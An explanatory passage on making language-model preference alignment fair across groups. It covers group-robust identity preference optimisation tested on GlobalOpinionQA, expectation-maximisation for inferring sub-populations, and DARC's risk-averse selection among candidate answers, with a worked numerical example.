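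Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. They compared ordinary and group-robust versions of identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss to keep the log-odds finite. The robust version lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the gap between countries. They expect the robust version to have little advantage when the groups are of similar size and difficulty.

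This experiment used real national populations, but the preferred answer in each training pair was the country's most popular one. People who favoured a different answer had no influence on which answer the model learned to prefer, so the method could protect a country but not a minority within it.

Other work tries to infer the sub-populations. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which sub-population and fitting a reward function to each. It then trains the language model for the sub-population with the lowest reward.

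### Choosing an answer that fewer people reject

With only A and B available, helping one group means disappointing the other. A language model can usually produce a third answer, and DARC makes use of this without retraining the model. It generates several candidates, collects multiple ratings $R$ of each and selects the one with the highest value of

$$-\frac1t\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-tR}\big].$$

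This is exponential tilting applied to raters instead of training examples, so it is again a worst case. Suppose nine people rate answer A at 5 and one rates it at 1, while all ten rate a compromise answer at 4. A has the higher mean, 4.6 against 4, but with $t = 1$ its value is 3.15 and the compromise's is 4, so DARC selects the compromise.

The method needs no group labels, but it cannot distinguish a sincere low rating from a careless one. It also needs several ratings of every candidate, which a deployed system rarely has. Instead of multiple ratings, Zou and colleagues therefore use the variation in a reward model's scores under small perturbations, and check this substitute against disagreement between human raters. The substitute can reveal a minority's objections only if the reward model's scores vary where people disagree.
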